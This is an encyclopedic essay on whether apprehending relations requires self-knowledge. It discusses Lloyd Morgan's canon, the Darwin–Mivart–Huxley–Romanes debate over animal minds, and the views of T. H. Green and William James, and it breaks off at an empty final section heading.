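# Sensing relations and apprehending them: which mental capacities require knowledge of one's own mind?

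## What is the difference between sensing a relation and apprehending it?

A person or an animal can respond to a relation between things without thinking about the relation. Similarly, a creature may feel pain or want food without thinking that it is in pain or that it wants something. Philosophers have long asked how much of mental life can go on without such reflection, and since the late nineteenth century psychologists have also studied the question experimentally. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894, revised 1903), gave one of the clearest accounts of the distinction between sensing a relation and apprehending it, starting with the example of a small child and three wafers.

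In Morgan's example, a child looks in turn at two red wafers and then a blue one. Passing from red to red feels different from passing from red to blue, but the child attends to the wafers and not to the transitions between them. Morgan then replaced the wafers with two sweets and a piece of coal or chalk. A child who has never considered likeness as such can still be aware that one sweet is like the other, and act on that awareness, while interested only in the sweets. As Morgan put it, the child *senses* the sweets as similar but does not *perceive* the similarity as a relation.

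*Sensing a relation* means responding differently depending on how things are related, without representing the relation itself. *Apprehending a relation* means representing it as a relation, so that one can attend to it, compare it or describe it. "Apprehend" is clearer here than "perceive", which most writers keep for ordinary seeing and hearing. Morgan also came to think "perceive" was a poor choice, and in a 1903 note he preferred to speak of rendering the relation focal "as such".

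Morgan divided consciousness into a clear centre, which he called "focal", and a dim surround, which he called "marginal" but considered still faintly conscious. Someone looking at a distant church spire sees the spire clearly and the countryside around it only vaguely. A practised cyclist keeps correcting the handlebars while attending to other things. On this view, a sensed relation lies in the margin, and apprehension brings it into the focus. Morgan argued that a mind can do this only by looking back over its own experience.

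Morgan admitted that a person cannot use introspection to observe a merely sensed relation in its original state, because something marginal stops being marginal, and seems slightly different, once the person attends to it. Language raises a similar difficulty. To say what the child is aware of, an adult has to use words like "similar" and "different", which name the very relation that the child has not yet apprehended. Morgan called this "the language of anticipation" and thought it was unavoidable. He also foresaw the complaint that he was cheating by slipping the relation into the child's experience at the start and then pretending to find it there. He replied that he had assumed only a felt passage from one thing to the next, which becomes a relation for the child once the child attends to it. This reply is coherent, but it depends on an assumption about what a small child's experience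 is like, as Morgan acknowledged.

Morgan had better evidence from what people can and cannot do. A boy of five or six who is asked how he performs a familiar task will want to demonstrate it. If he has to explain it in words, he soon gets lost, because a description has to mention relations that he has so far only sensed. Morgan thought that the boy lacked the ideas and not just the words, though his puzzlement could come from lacking either. Adults, too, often sense relations that they cannot describe. Morgan reported that he could perceive as many as sixty-four sounds as a group without counting them. He also suggested looking at a target, then shutting one's eyes, raising a pistol and firing. The first shot tends to go high and to the left, and the second corrects the error or overcorrects it. Morgan concluded that the shooter must feel the position of the arm quite accurately, even though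 few marksmen could say which muscles they had adjusted. The correction does show that the shooter retains accurate information about the first attempt, but it does not show that the shooter is conscious of that information. It is therefore safer to define sensing a relation by the response, leaving open how much of the relation anyone feels.

### Using a relation and knowing one's own mind

The contrast so far concerns relations in the world. A different contrast, between having a mental state and being aware of having it, concerns the mind itself. In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher David DeGrazia illustrates it with a newborn baby in pain. If the baby can feel pain before it has any awareness of itself as a distinct being, then it can be in pain without being aware *that* it is.

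A *first-order state*, such as seeing a hare, is a mental state about something other than the subject's own mental states. A *second-order representation*, such as the thought that one sees a hare, represents one of the subject's own mental states. *Reflective recognition* means recognising a state of one's own as a state of one's own, through a second-order representation that the subject can use. A walker who thinks "I only glimpsed it, so it may have been a rabbit" is using such a representation, because her thought about her own seeing changes how far she trusts it.

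All four combinations of these two contrasts seem to occur in ordinary life. Writers often treat the contrasts as one, probably because reflective adults tend to do both things at once.

| | Having a mental state without recognising it | Recognising the state as one's own |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing the relation** | A child takes the second sweet and leaves the chalk, thinking only of sweets. | A visitor feels uneasy in a room and knows that she feels uneasy, but has not picked out what bothers her: one picture hangs lower than its neighbour. |
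| **Apprehending the relation** | A carpenter remarks that one shelf is longer than the other, thinking only of the shelves. | A witness says that the second man was taller than the first, and adds that she is unsure of her memory. |

The carpenter is the contested case. He represents the difference in length as a difference and can describe it, yet nothing in the example requires him to think about his own mind. Morgan would have objected, because he held that for a psychologist the likeness of two wafers is a transition in consciousness, so attending to it already involves some looking within, if only of an "embryonic" kind. But he also granted that a physicist is right to treat the same relation as a fact about external things, and the carpenter seems to treat the difference in length that way.

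The central question of the subject is whether the two contrasts go together. If apprehending a relation always involves recognising a state of one's own, then showing that an animal compares two lengths as lengths would also show that it has some knowledge of its own mind. If the contrasts are independent, success at comparison is no evidence of self-knowledge, and an animal might know that it is uncertain while having little grasp of relations in the world.

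### Four things that people call self-awareness

The term "self-awareness" is too broad to help much here, because it covers abilities with quite different requirements. DeGrazia argues against treating it as a single thing, and his list includes a social kind, the awareness of one's place in a group. Four kinds matter most for the question of relations and reflection.

The most widespread capacity is probably bodily self-location, which means keeping track of one's own body as distinct from its surroundings and as something one can move. DeGrazia describes an infant who finds that when she touches her foot, she feels it in both her hand and her foot, but when she grabs a plastic block, she feels it only in her hand. A dog that runs into the yard to fetch a bone must likewise register where it is and what it can do. None of this requires a thought about thinking. It does seem to require some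 integration, and DeGrazia cites an experiment on frogs that suggests how an animal might lack it. A surgeon rewired a frog's visual system so that the frog snapped at prey on the wrong side, left for right, yet it still steered correctly around obstacles. One set of connections guided the snapping and another the walking, apparently without a shared map of where the frog was. DeGrazia notes that this is just one experiment and relies little on it.

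Some philosophers think every conscious experience includes a second kind of self-awareness. If someone asks me about the pain in my foot, I reflect on the pain to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, "prereflective" self-consciousness is the awareness I had of the experience before I reflected on it, simply in living through it. *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?* credits Descartes with the idea of an essential tie between consciousness and self-consciousness, and Husserl, Heidegger and Sartre with carrying it on. Most recent analytic philosophers, however, think a subject can be conscious without being self-conscious. Even if the phenomenologists are right and a dog in pain has this implicit awareness, it does not follow that the dog can pick out its pain as a state it is in, or make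 any use of that fact.

Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. A quiz contestant who passes on a question because she can't recall the answer is using metacognition, and so is a reader who slows down when a paragraph stops making sense. The reader may do this without ever thinking "I am confused". Such monitoring can involve reflective recognition, but the behaviour alone does not show that it does.

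The most demanding of the four is the concept of oneself as a thinker, a being that has beliefs and may be wrong in them. Anyone who thinks "I was sure the shop was open, and I was mistaken" has this concept. DeGrazia's "narrative identity", the sense of one's life as something like a story, builds on such a concept, and he supposes that human beings usually begin to have this sense at three or four. He remembers when his own began. He used to say "three" when asked his age because he had heard others give that answer for him, until one day he understood that the number measured how long he had lived.

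Certain disorders show more clearly that these abilities are separate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Self-Consciousness* describes patients who insist that a paralysed limb is not part of their body, and patients with alien hand syndrome, in whom a hand makes purposeful movements that they did not intend. Someone who tells a doctor "that arm is not mine" still has a concept of herself, but her awareness of her body is impaired.

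### Morgan's canon

A dog or an infant may behave the same way whether it senses a relation or apprehends it, so an observer may be unable to tell which it is doing. Morgan proposed that investigators should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it, a rule psychologists now call Morgan's canon. In 1903 he reworded the rule in terms of "processes" that stand lower in "psychological evolution and development". He also added that the canon allows an explanation by a higher process when independent evidence already shows that the animal has it. Morgan's own terrier learned by trial and error to carry a heavy-knobbed stick near the knob, and he credited it only with sensing the balance point.

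Morgan's reason for the rule was evolutionary. He considered three ways an animal's mind might compare with a human one. The animal might have the lower human faculties at or near full strength and lack the higher ones, it might have every human faculty on a smaller scale, or each faculty might vary separately from species to species, according to what is useful in that species' way of life. Morgan thought evolution made the third possibility the most likely, and it allows a faculty to be absent altogether. An investigator therefore has no right to assume that an animal has a higher faculty merely because humans have it. Morgan also saw no practical use in a terrier's apprehending relations. He thought apprehending them becomes useful once creatures describe things to one another, and he knew of no good evidence that any animal does.

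Philosophers have generally found Morgan's argument for his canon badly flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, think those philosophers have misjudged it. On their reading, the argument needs two premises: an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. The first premise implies that an animal is never more likely to have the higher faculty than the lower, whatever the evidence, but that would be true even if every animal had both. The question is whether an animal has both faculties or only the lower one, and only the premise about advantage bears on that. This premise is also the weaker of the two, since applying it requires knowing what a faculty would be good for. Morgan conceded that some of the higher animals might apprehend relations without yet communicating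 about them.

Many later readers have defended the canon as a version of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Morgan had already rejected that defence. He pointed out that it is often *simpler* to suppose that a clever animal reasons as we do, and that simplicity is no proof of truth. A sudden rift in the earth, for example, would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than ages of erosion by a river. Fitzpatrick adds in *Against Morgan's Canon* that a "lower" process, which usually means a less sophisticated one, can make for a more complicated explanation. Explaining a performance by learned associations, for instance, may require assuming a good deal about what the animal has met before. Evolutionary history can also favour the more sophisticated explanation. If chimpanzees and human beings behave alike, a single sophisticated mechanism inherited from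 a common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than two mechanisms that arose separately. If the canon is read as a preference for simplicity, what it recommends depends on which notion of simplicity one has in mind, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes.

It is also unclear what an investigator should conclude after applying the canon. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, found that Morgan sometimes used the rule only to say that nobody had yet shown the higher faculty, and sometimes to conclude that the lower explanation was correct. In the terrier's case, the cautious version says only that we have no evidence that the dog apprehends the balance point, while the bolder version concludes that it does not. Behaviour that fits both explanations supports only the cautious version. The bolder one also requires Morgan's evolutionary premises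 or some equivalent assumption. Fitzpatrick argues that investigators should stay neutral when the evidence does not favour either explanation, because crediting an animal with too little is as much an error as crediting it with too much.

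## Does the difference separate minds in kind or only in degree?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the minds of human beings and the higher mammals differ only in degree, as a good memory differs from a poor one. That July, the *Quarterly Review* printed an unsigned attack on the book by the English zoologist St George Mivart. He allowed that if the lower animals had evolved, the human body probably had too, but he thought the human mind differed from an animal's in kind, so that no increase in an animal's mental powers would ever amount to reason.

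Mivart began with movements that involve no feeling at all. A man whose broken spine has left his legs numb may still draw his foot away when someone tickles it, and a decapitated frog will bring its hind feet together to push off something that irritates its skin. He then distinguished six kinds of action that the nervous system serves:

1. Reflex action: a movement follows a stimulus without sensation or thought.
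2. Sensation: the creature feels the stimulus, and the feeling brings about the response.
3. Sensible perception: sensations lead the creature to observe an object.
4. Association: sensations and perceptions combine into larger and larger groups.
5. Self-consciousness: a person reflects on sensations and perceptions, recognises them as his own, and recognises himself as the one who has them.
6. Reason: a person asks what these sensations and perceptions are, and why they are.

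Mivart granted animals the first four, in any degree of complexity, and denied them the last two. Darwin had described a dog that obeyed him at once after a separation of five years and two days. Mivart considered this only association. He thought animals can have all sorts of first-order states but do not reflectively recognize them, or as he put it, they do not "know that they know".

Mivart offered a criterion to show that this was a difference in kind. Two faculties differ in kind, he argued, if a creature can possess one in perfection without possessing the other. The case is stronger if one faculty tends to shrink as the other grows. He pointed to ants and bees, which show instinct at its height although few people credit them with reason.

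He added that we need not suppose that animals reason if simpler faculties could explain what they do. Morgan later refused to base his canon on this kind of appeal to economy. He also argued that if animals had ever possessed the germs of reason, those germs would have grown into something unmistakable in the vast time since the earliest fossils. This assumes that reason would have been useful in every animal's way of life. Darwin could also have replied that the germs did grow in one line of descent, the one that led to human beings.

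### The gamekeeper and the greyhound

The biologist T. H. Huxley replied to Mivart within months, in *Mr. Darwin's Critics* (1871). Mivart had written that no amount of sensation would make even the most rudimentary thought. Huxley answered that no amount of sound makes an echo, yet nobody supposes that an echo is totally different in nature from a sound. The comparison suits a memory, if a memory is a faint copy of a sensation, but not the thought that a sensation is one's own, because that thought is not a copy of the sensation.

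Huxley's main argument concerned a gamekeeper out coursing, which is hunting hares with hounds that chase by sight. He has a greyhound on the leash when a hare crosses the field. All he receives from outside is a visual sensation. He then thinks that there is an object at a certain distance, notices that it resembles hares he remembers, wants to catch it, and lets the dog go. While he was learning the job, he was conscious of nearly every step. After years of practice, he is no longer conscious of most of them, and he releases the dog "without thinking about it". The series of steps was certainly reasoning at first. Huxley asked whether it stops being reasoning once the man is no longer conscious of it.

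Huxley thought not, because he took reasoning to be any process, conscious or not, that marks in some way that things exist, that they occur together or one after another, or that they are alike or unlike. Nobody denies that Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator is a calculating machine just because it is unconscious, and Huxley saw no better reason to deny that an unconscious process can reason. The greyhound's nervous system is very like the man's, and the nerves between its eyes and its muscles go through similar changes when it sees the hare, so he concluded that the greyhound reasons too. He admitted that nobody can tell whether consciousness like ours accompanies the process in the dog. But he added that anyone who therefore refuses to believe that a dog thinks should also refuse to believe that it feels, since the evidence in both cases is the animal's likeness to us in structure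 and behaviour.

The practised gamekeeper shows that a skill can outlast the conscious thinking used to learn it. It is less clear what this implies about the greyhound, because the man acquired his skill through conscious steps and the dog may have acquired a similar one in another way. Huxley also described the trainee as "conscious of seeing something", which could mean that he is aware of the hare or that he is aware of his own seeing. Mivart denied animals only the awareness of their own seeing.

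Huxley's definition of reasoning is also very broad, covering sensing a relation as well as apprehending one. Mivart, in *The Origin of Human Reason* (1889), observed that a sieve "discriminates" between coal dust and cinders. He called this *material* discrimination, in contrast to *formal* discrimination, which is telling things apart intentionally. A sieve marks a difference in some way, so Huxley would need to say what more reasoning requires.

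Huxley thought Mivart had conceded the argument by granting animals the first four kinds of action, including sensible perception, which Huxley took to be everything an evolutionist needed. He also objected to Mivart's description of what animals have as mental images joined by association. Huxley argued that a greyhound with nothing else could not judge how far off the hare was, see that it was like other hares, or want to catch it, so it would not chase the hare at all. This is not quite fair to Mivart, who left emotion out of his list of six but credited animals with it on the next page. The chase also shows only that the dog behaves differently when the hare is near and when it is far away, which Mivart could attribute to association rather than to a judgment of distance.

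Huxley thought Mivart surrendered a second time when he defined reason as asking what our sensations are and why we have them. Huxley wondered how many of the country squires and parsons who read the *Quarterly Review* had ever asked themselves such questions. Either most people lack reason, he argued, which is absurd, or reason is among the four faculties Mivart had already granted to animals. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks ordinary reasoning consists of such questions. But a difference between human and animal faculties concerns what each is able to do, and a squire who has never wondered why he sees colours can begin to wonder when a neighbour brings it up. Mivart needed to claim only that the squire, unlike the greyhound, could ask the question.

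### Recepts and the flytrap

Huxley had defended continuity without describing what might lie between an animal's perceptions and a human being's thoughts. George John Romanes, a naturalist and follower of Darwin, tried to describe it in *Mental Evolution in Man* (1888). He started from John Locke's view that animals have ideas of particular things but cannot form abstract ones, and argued that this left out a large class of ideas between the two, for which psychologists had no word. He called these ideas *recepts*.

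| Romanes's term | What it is | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a percept | An idea of one particular thing | From perceiving that thing |
| Recept | An unnamed idea of a sort of thing | By itself, from repeated experience of similar things |
| Concept | A named idea of a sort of thing, which the thinker can consider as an idea | By deliberately putting experiences together and naming the result |

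Someone who has seen several monkey-puzzle trees forms a composite idea of them without effort, because their likenesses are obvious and recur often. Romanes thought that infants and animals form such ideas too. The physiologist William Preyer reported that his child, at eight months, treated all glass bottles as belonging with its feeding bottle. A dog that comes across a strange dog's scent bristles for a fight, although it does not know which dog left it. An animal offered unfamiliar food will examine it before eating or refusing it, and Romanes took this to prove that the animal has general ideas of "Good-for-eating" and "Not-good-for-eating". He pointed out that people do not need words to choose food by smell either, so there is no reason to think that the process in animals is different.

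Mivart accepted the middle class of ideas and was willing to use the new word "recept" for them. He remarked that Thomas Aquinas and other medieval philosophers had described the same thing six hundred years earlier. But he denied that a recept is on the way to being a concept. Romanes had compared forming a general idea to making one of Francis Galton's composite photographs, which blend several pictures on one plate into a single image. Mivart replied that such a photograph is still one particular picture, however many people sat for it. The concept of a triangle is the same whether a person sees a triangle, feels one or hears one described, and no image could be common to all three. He also thought that concepts arise without naming or reflection, and so disagreed with Romanes and, later, with Morgan.

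Mivart answered the example of the animal and its morsel with a parody. The leaf of a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect but not on something it cannot digest. If the insect is too small to be worth catching, the leaf opens again and lets it go. By Romanes's reasoning, this plant, which nobody credits even with sensation, must have the abstract idea "Suitable-for-nutrition" and the still more abstract idea "Big-enough-to-be-worth-a-prolonged-effort".

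The parody works against Romanes's inference. A plant can sort things into the edible and the inedible, so doing this doesn't prove that an animal has a general idea. The parody works less well as an argument that dogs have no general ideas, because a dog, unlike a flytrap, resembles us in its nervous system and its capacity to learn. Mivart then assumed the point he and Romanes were disputing when he said that, since we know animals to be fundamentally different from ourselves, we should expect similar actions to have different causes in them.

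They agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both held that animals form recepts but not concepts, and both drew the line at self-consciousness. They disagreed about whether a mind limited to recepts could have developed into one capable of concepts. Mivart held that this was impossible in principle. A man may say in everyday speech that he likes three kinds of toast, but Mivart argued that a real difference of kind "cannot be evolved", because a nature is either present or absent.

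The psychologist James Sully also criticized Romanes, although he agreed that animal and human intelligence were continuous. In an 1891 review, Sully complained that inserting intermediate stages could not do away with the broad distinctions psychologists draw. Romanes drafted a reply, *Letter to Editor of Nineteenth Century in answer to Sully's criticisms*, which seems never to have appeared in print. He wrote that people might as well have told Darwin that intermediate species could not do away with the distinctions between existing ones. Evolution was gradual, he argued, and his stages were only convenient marks along a continuous process, like the stages embryologists mark off in an embryo's growth. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because an embryologist can watch an embryo pass from one stage to the next, whereas Romanes had to infer that animal minds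 had ever passed from recepts to concepts.

The same draft clarifies Romanes's view of self-consciousness. Sully had read him as saying that nobody can name an idea without first reflecting on it as his own. Romanes called that absurd. He had meant that the namer must be *capable* of thinking about a name as a name, whether or not he does so on a given occasion. Mivart needed the same distinction to answer Huxley about the squire.

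### Morgan's old materials

Morgan agreed with Mivart that there was a "radical difference" between human beings and animals, and he placed it in the apprehension of relations. He based this view on the evidence so far and said he would change his mind if careful experiments contradicted it. But he was as convinced as Romanes that the human capacity had evolved, because he thought it worked on what sense-experience already contains. He wrote that consciousness is "dealing in a new way with old materials", which are the transitions that a child or an animal senses only marginally.

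Morgan did not think that the product had to resemble its ingredients. Carbon and sulphur combine to form carbon disulphide, a colourless liquid quite unlike either of them. He used this example to explain how nerve impulses that nobody feels could combine into a sensation of distance or solidity. He wrote that chemists cannot say why the compound has the properties it does, but they do not conclude that the cause is supernatural, and he asked psychologists to take the same attitude. This directly answers Mivart's claim that concepts are too unlike sensations to have come from them.

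One of Morgan's cases shows how he could hold both views at once. A Maltese terrier had learned to earn its dessert by walking round a long dining table on its hind legs. After a while the family noticed that it was finishing the circuit much faster. It was dropping to all fours at the far end, where nobody could see it, glancing back now and then, and rising again as it came back into view. Morgan thought the dog could have learned the trick by association, after finding that it got no dessert when people saw it on all fours. To lie, it would have needed the further thought that the diners *supposed* it to be on its hind legs. He called its deceit material and not formal, terms that Mivart had applied to sieves and people. Morgan admitted that his reconstruction was only a guess, since nobody had recorded how the habit developed. But it let him agree with Mivart about what the dog lacked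 without agreeing that evolution could never supply it.

Morgan conceded that the origin of this capacity was among the hardest steps in mental development to explain, and that his own explanation was incomplete. The chemical comparison shows that a natural process can produce something new, but not which process produced this capacity. His suggestion that people needed to describe things to one another gives a reason the capacity would have been useful once it appeared, but does not explain what changed in the mind or brain to make it possible.

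### Does separability rule out descent?

Mivart's case has two steps. First, animals have the first four faculties without the last two, so the two groups differ in kind. Second, what differs in kind cannot have evolved, so human reason did not develop from anything in animals. But "kind" changes meaning between the steps. By the 1871 criterion, a difference in kind requires only that a creature can have one faculty without the other. The 1889 argument requires a much stronger difference, a nature that is wholly present or wholly absent and that nothing else could turn into.

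Speech and reading meet the criterion because a person can speak a language perfectly and be unable to read a word of it. Yet children learn to read by building on the speech they already have, and for a year or two they can only partly read. The criterion correctly identifies reading as a distinct ability that a fluent speaker may lack, but it doesn't explain how anyone learns to read.

If one capacity evolved from another, we should expect to find the older one without the newer. The ancestors had the older capacity first, and any descendants that never developed the newer one will have only the older. Mivart's theory and Darwin's therefore both predict animals that perceive and associate but do not reflect, so finding such animals cannot decide between the theories. Mivart himself held that the animal faculties can operate without the intellect, but that the intellect cannot show itself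 without them. This one-way dependence is common where one thing has been built on another.

Bees and ants do not show a difference in kind either. Instinct and reason may vary inversely because animals with different ways of life benefit from different abilities. Romanes noted that if lacking a special instinct, such as web-spinning, made human minds different in kind from animal minds, then a spider's mind would also have to differ in kind from a bird's.

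Reflection could have arrived by degrees even if, as the remaining argument claims, it is either present or absent. On a given occasion a creature either recognises that it is in pain or does not. But it might recognise pain and never recognise doubt, or do so rarely and unreliably, or make little use of the recognition. The capacity can grow in all these respects even if each exercise of it is all or nothing. Sudden breaks are also no sign of a separate origin. One of Mivart's own examples of a break in nature was fertilisation, where there is a real break between the instant before the two sex cells touch and the instant after, but ordinary movement brings it about.

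To rule out descent, Mivart needed to show that no change to the lower faculties could produce the higher ones. His argument about the triangle comes closest. It gives a good reason to deny that a concept is a blend of images, which counts against part of Romanes's account, but it does not show that a brain able to form images could never have been modified to form concepts too.

The growth of a child is the nearest thing to an observed transition, and Romanes emphasized it. Every human mind starts from nothing and develops without any visible leap, passing through stages that resemble the minds of various animals. This shows that a living thing can go gradually from having no use of reason to having it, though not that a species ever did so. Mivart replied that an infant already has a rational nature, which its immature body keeps from showing, and that we can tell this from how infants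 turn out. No observation of a child's gradual progress could count against this view, because Mivart would take each new sign of reason as the appearance of something present from the start.

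## Must a mind look back on itself to apprehend a relation?

Mivart and Romanes drew the line between animal and human minds at self-consciousness, and Morgan drew it at the apprehension of relations. These come to nearly the same thing if Morgan was right that nobody can apprehend a relation without looking back over their own consciousness. His argument runs as follows:

1. A relation holds between two terms, so nobody can apprehend it completely until both have appeared.
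2. While attention is passing from the first term to the second, the second has not yet appeared.
3. Once the second term has appeared, it holds the person's attention, and the passage that led to it does not.
4. The relation can therefore come into focus only when the person looks back.
5. What the person looks back on is the course of their own consciousness, so apprehending a relation involves introspection.

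Morgan illustrated this with two printed points, *a* and *c*. To attend to the relation between them, a reader first looks at *a*, with *c* in the dim margin of consciousness, and then at *c*, with *a* in the margin. Finally, the reader looks at the empty space between the points, which puts both in the margin, and can now attend to their relation.

Morgan saw that this last step looks like direct perception, and he asked where reflection came in. He answered that the relation can be in focus only after each point has been in focus, so the reader's present thought draws on the moments before it. He added that the thought represents the transition between two impressions, and he could not see how anyone could perceive a completed transition without looking back. But he conceded that the reflection here is "only embryonic and germinal".

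He then added a third point, *b*, as far from *c* as *c* is from *a* and in the same direction. A reader who has apprehended the relation of *a* to *c*, and then that of *c* to *b*, can go on to notice that the two relations are alike.

| | First state | Second state | What then comes into focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two points** | Seeing *a* | Seeing *c* | The relation of *a* to *c* |
| **Three points** | Apprehending the relation of *a* to *c* | Apprehending the relation of *c* to *b* | The likeness of the two relations |

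Morgan thought that comparing relations was more complex but required no new kind of ability. To show that relations can also differ, he put two more points, *d* and *e*, on opposite sides of *c*, so that the step from *c* to either one is shorter than the step from *c* to *a* and goes in a different direction. If Morgan was right, a creature that can apprehend one relation but fails to compare two should fail only because the task is harder. This prediction bears on the relational matching tests that experimenters later gave to animals.

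### Holding two terms together

Morgan's claim that the second term is missing while attention moves fits two notes played in succession better than two points on a page, since both points are in view throughout. In a later chapter, Morgan said that the points are still present at the margin of consciousness when the reader perceives their relation. He thought that even with the notes, the first is still fading when the second becomes the focus. If both terms are present, however dimly, a person may be able to apprehend the relation between them without looking back.

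Morgan could reply that one still had to attend to each term in turn. The American psychologist William James agreed in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and he had some evidence. If someone touches your back with the two points of a compass, one after the other, you can easily tell that they touched different places. If both points touch at once, they may feel like one even when they are two or three inches apart. James concluded that nobody can perceive two things as different at the same moment without having earlier attended to each in turn. Adults seem to take in many differences at a glance, which he attributed to long practice.

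James's observations show that succession makes comparison easier, which is less than he concluded from them. But even if he and Morgan were right that we must attend to each term in turn to apprehend a relation, we could still apprehend it without thinking about those acts of attention, just as a walker who has climbed a hill can look at the view without thinking about the climb.

### Looking back at things and looking back at one's seeing

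The step from looking back to introspection is the weakest part of the argument. A woman who has watched two cars go by may look back on the cars and judge that the second was faster. She would instead be looking back on her own seeing if she thought that she had only glimpsed the first one.

As a psychologist, Morgan treated the likeness of his two red wafers as a transition in consciousness, so he did not separate the two. We can find out what a judgment is about by asking what would make it false. Suppose a child looks at one red wafer, and somebody changes the lamp before she looks at the other, so that the second looks brown. Her experience has passed from one colour to another, but if she says the wafers are different colours, she is wrong. Her judgment is therefore about the wafers, even though she reached it through the change in her experience.

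The printed points support the same conclusion. The distance from *a* to *c* is also the distance from *c* to *a*, but moving one's eyes to the right is a different event from moving them back. So a reader who apprehends the distance is not simply apprehending one of those movements of attention.

Morgan's 1903 note came closer to this view. He now wrote that the essential process was to disentangle relations as distinct factors in thought, and he credited the psychologist G. F. Stout with showing that people do this mainly by comparing things. A person can compare two wafers without comparing two experiences of wafers, so this version of the theory depends much less on introspection.

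### Green's self-conscious subject

The British philosopher T. H. Green had started from a similar puzzle and reached a much stronger conclusion in *Prolegomena to Ethics*, which he left nearly complete when he died in 1882. Feelings come one after another, he argued, and each is over when the next arrives. But the two terms of a relation must be present together, even when the relation is that one came before the other. Green inferred that "no feeling, as such or as felt, is a relation", and that nobody feels even the relation between two feelings. He thought that something outside the series must hold the feelings together without fusing them into one, and that only a subject that distinguishes itself from its feelings could do this.

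Green applied the argument to every relation, including the relation between two atoms. He did not think that facts come into existence when a particular person learns of them, so he could not make them depend on any one human mind. He instead proposed a single divine consciousness of which individual minds are parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* explains. He allowed that animals might feel without thinking. In that case, he held, their feelings do stand in relations, but those relations exist for a thinking consciousness and not for the animals themselves.

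Green was right that something must represent both terms of a relation together. A thought of one shelf followed by a thought of another is not yet the thought that the second is longer. But it does not follow that whatever represents both terms must also distinguish itself from them. A photograph of two people side by side can show which of them is taller without showing the camera. A photograph apprehends nothing, but the example shows that representing two items together is separable from representing whatever does the representing, although Green joined them.

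A. C. Bradley, who prepared Green's book for publication, wrote a brief summary of each section. According to this summary, Green held that all experience depends on the conception of a single order of relations, but not that everyone is aware of having that conception. At first it operates in a person's experience "without being reflected on". So even if Green was right about the self-conscious subject, a person could apprehend a relation without recognising any state as her own.

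### James's feeling of "and"

James quoted and rejected Green's denial that anyone feels a relation. He thought that Green's school and the empiricists it attacked had both made the mistake of treating thoughts and sensations as separate items, like dominoes laid side by side. Neither side could then find an item that was the feeling of a relation. Some empiricists therefore doubted that relations were real, while Green's side said that a higher intellect knew them.

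James compared the stream of consciousness to a bird that alternates between flying and perching. The perches are the things we dwell on, and the flights are mostly thoughts of the relations between them. He wrote that we ought to speak of "a feeling of *and*" or "a feeling of *if*" as readily as of a feeling of cold. When thunder follows silence, for example, we hear it *as* breaking the silence, and it would sound different if it followed earlier thunder.

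James used this idea to solve the puzzle about two terms. Suppose a person experiences *m* and then *n*. Green thought the person has two separate feelings and needs a self to bring them together. According to James, the person has a feeling of *m*, then a felt shock of difference, and then a single thought of "*n*-different-from-*m*". The feeling of *m* is gone by then, but it has left a trace that affects what comes next. The last thought can be about *m* without containing it, just as a thought can be about next week. James admitted that he was only describing this sequence, and he expected brain research to explain it one day.

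If James was right, the relation is still in mind when the second term arrives, because the person experiences that term as different from the first. But this may not amount to apprehending the difference. James noted that someone can hear that two notes differ without knowing which is higher, and Morgan might have called that sensing a difference. James also held that the difference lingers in memory along with the two terms, which lets a person judge how they compare. The listener can then attend to the difference between the notes without attending to her own hearing.

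James's account also suggests an objection to Morgan that neither of them stated. James thought that introspection is very bad at catching transitions in consciousness. Anyone who tries to examine one, he wrote, is like someone who seizes a spinning top to catch its motion. Morgan admitted that a marginal transition seems different once a person attends to it. Yet people are good at seeing which of two sticks is longer. If they did this by introspecting a transition, we would expect them to find it much harder than they do.

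James also argued more generally that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it. He called the opposite view "perfectly wanton", and compared it to claiming that a person cannot dream without dreaming that she dreams. As part of his evidence, he cited a Dr Shoemaker of Philadelphia, who described a stage of ether intoxication in which experience consisted entirely of two endless parallel lines, rushing along against a misty background, and a whirring sound that seemed connected with them. The experience included no idea of anyone looking at the lines.

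This case is close to what the question requires, because being parallel is a relation. But the description was given afterwards. While under the ether, Shoemaker's subject may only have sensed how the lines lay, and first thought of them as parallel when looking back. A person may also forget a fleeting thought about herself by the time she wakes. The case is therefore weak evidence, but James's general point does not depend on it. He needed only to show that his opponents had given no good reason to think that every thought about an object includes a thought about oneself.

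### Mivart and the setting sun

Morgan extended his theory from particular relations to general ideas. In one example, two billiard balls lie a span apart, and then two pieces of chalk take their place. Morgan thought that after enough such changes, a person could look back over the different cases and form a general idea of that distance. He considered this an extension of the same kind of reflection. But a person can look back over the balls and chalk without considering her own experience of them.

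Mivart thought that reflection was unnecessary, even for general ideas. In his view, abstraction means picking out a quality or condition that really exists in things, and the intellect does this directly and spontaneously once a person has perceived enough similar things. He observed that we constantly apprehend things without noticing that we do so, and that we rarely notice our own thinking.

Mivart repeated a story about an eighteen-month-old girl, which Romanes had taken from the French writer Hippolyte Taine. The girl's mother used to hide behind furniture and say "coucou", and adults told the girl "ça brûle" ("it burns") when her food was too hot or she went too near a candle. One day she watched the sun set behind a hill and said "'a b'ule coucou". Mivart concluded that she had formed concepts of a hot thing and of hiding behind something, though she could hardly speak.

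The girl used "coucou" for both her mother behind the furniture and the sun behind the hill, as we would expect if she had separated the relation from the things that stood in it. She might instead have learned to say the word whenever something disappeared, without thinking about what was in front of it. Neither explanation requires her to have been thinking about her own mind.

Mivart still believed that only self-conscious beings have concepts. That is a claim about which abilities occur together, and it could be true even if nobody used one ability to exercise the other. Most people who can read can also sing, for example, but they do not need to sing in order to read.

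### Children who can balance a block but not explain it

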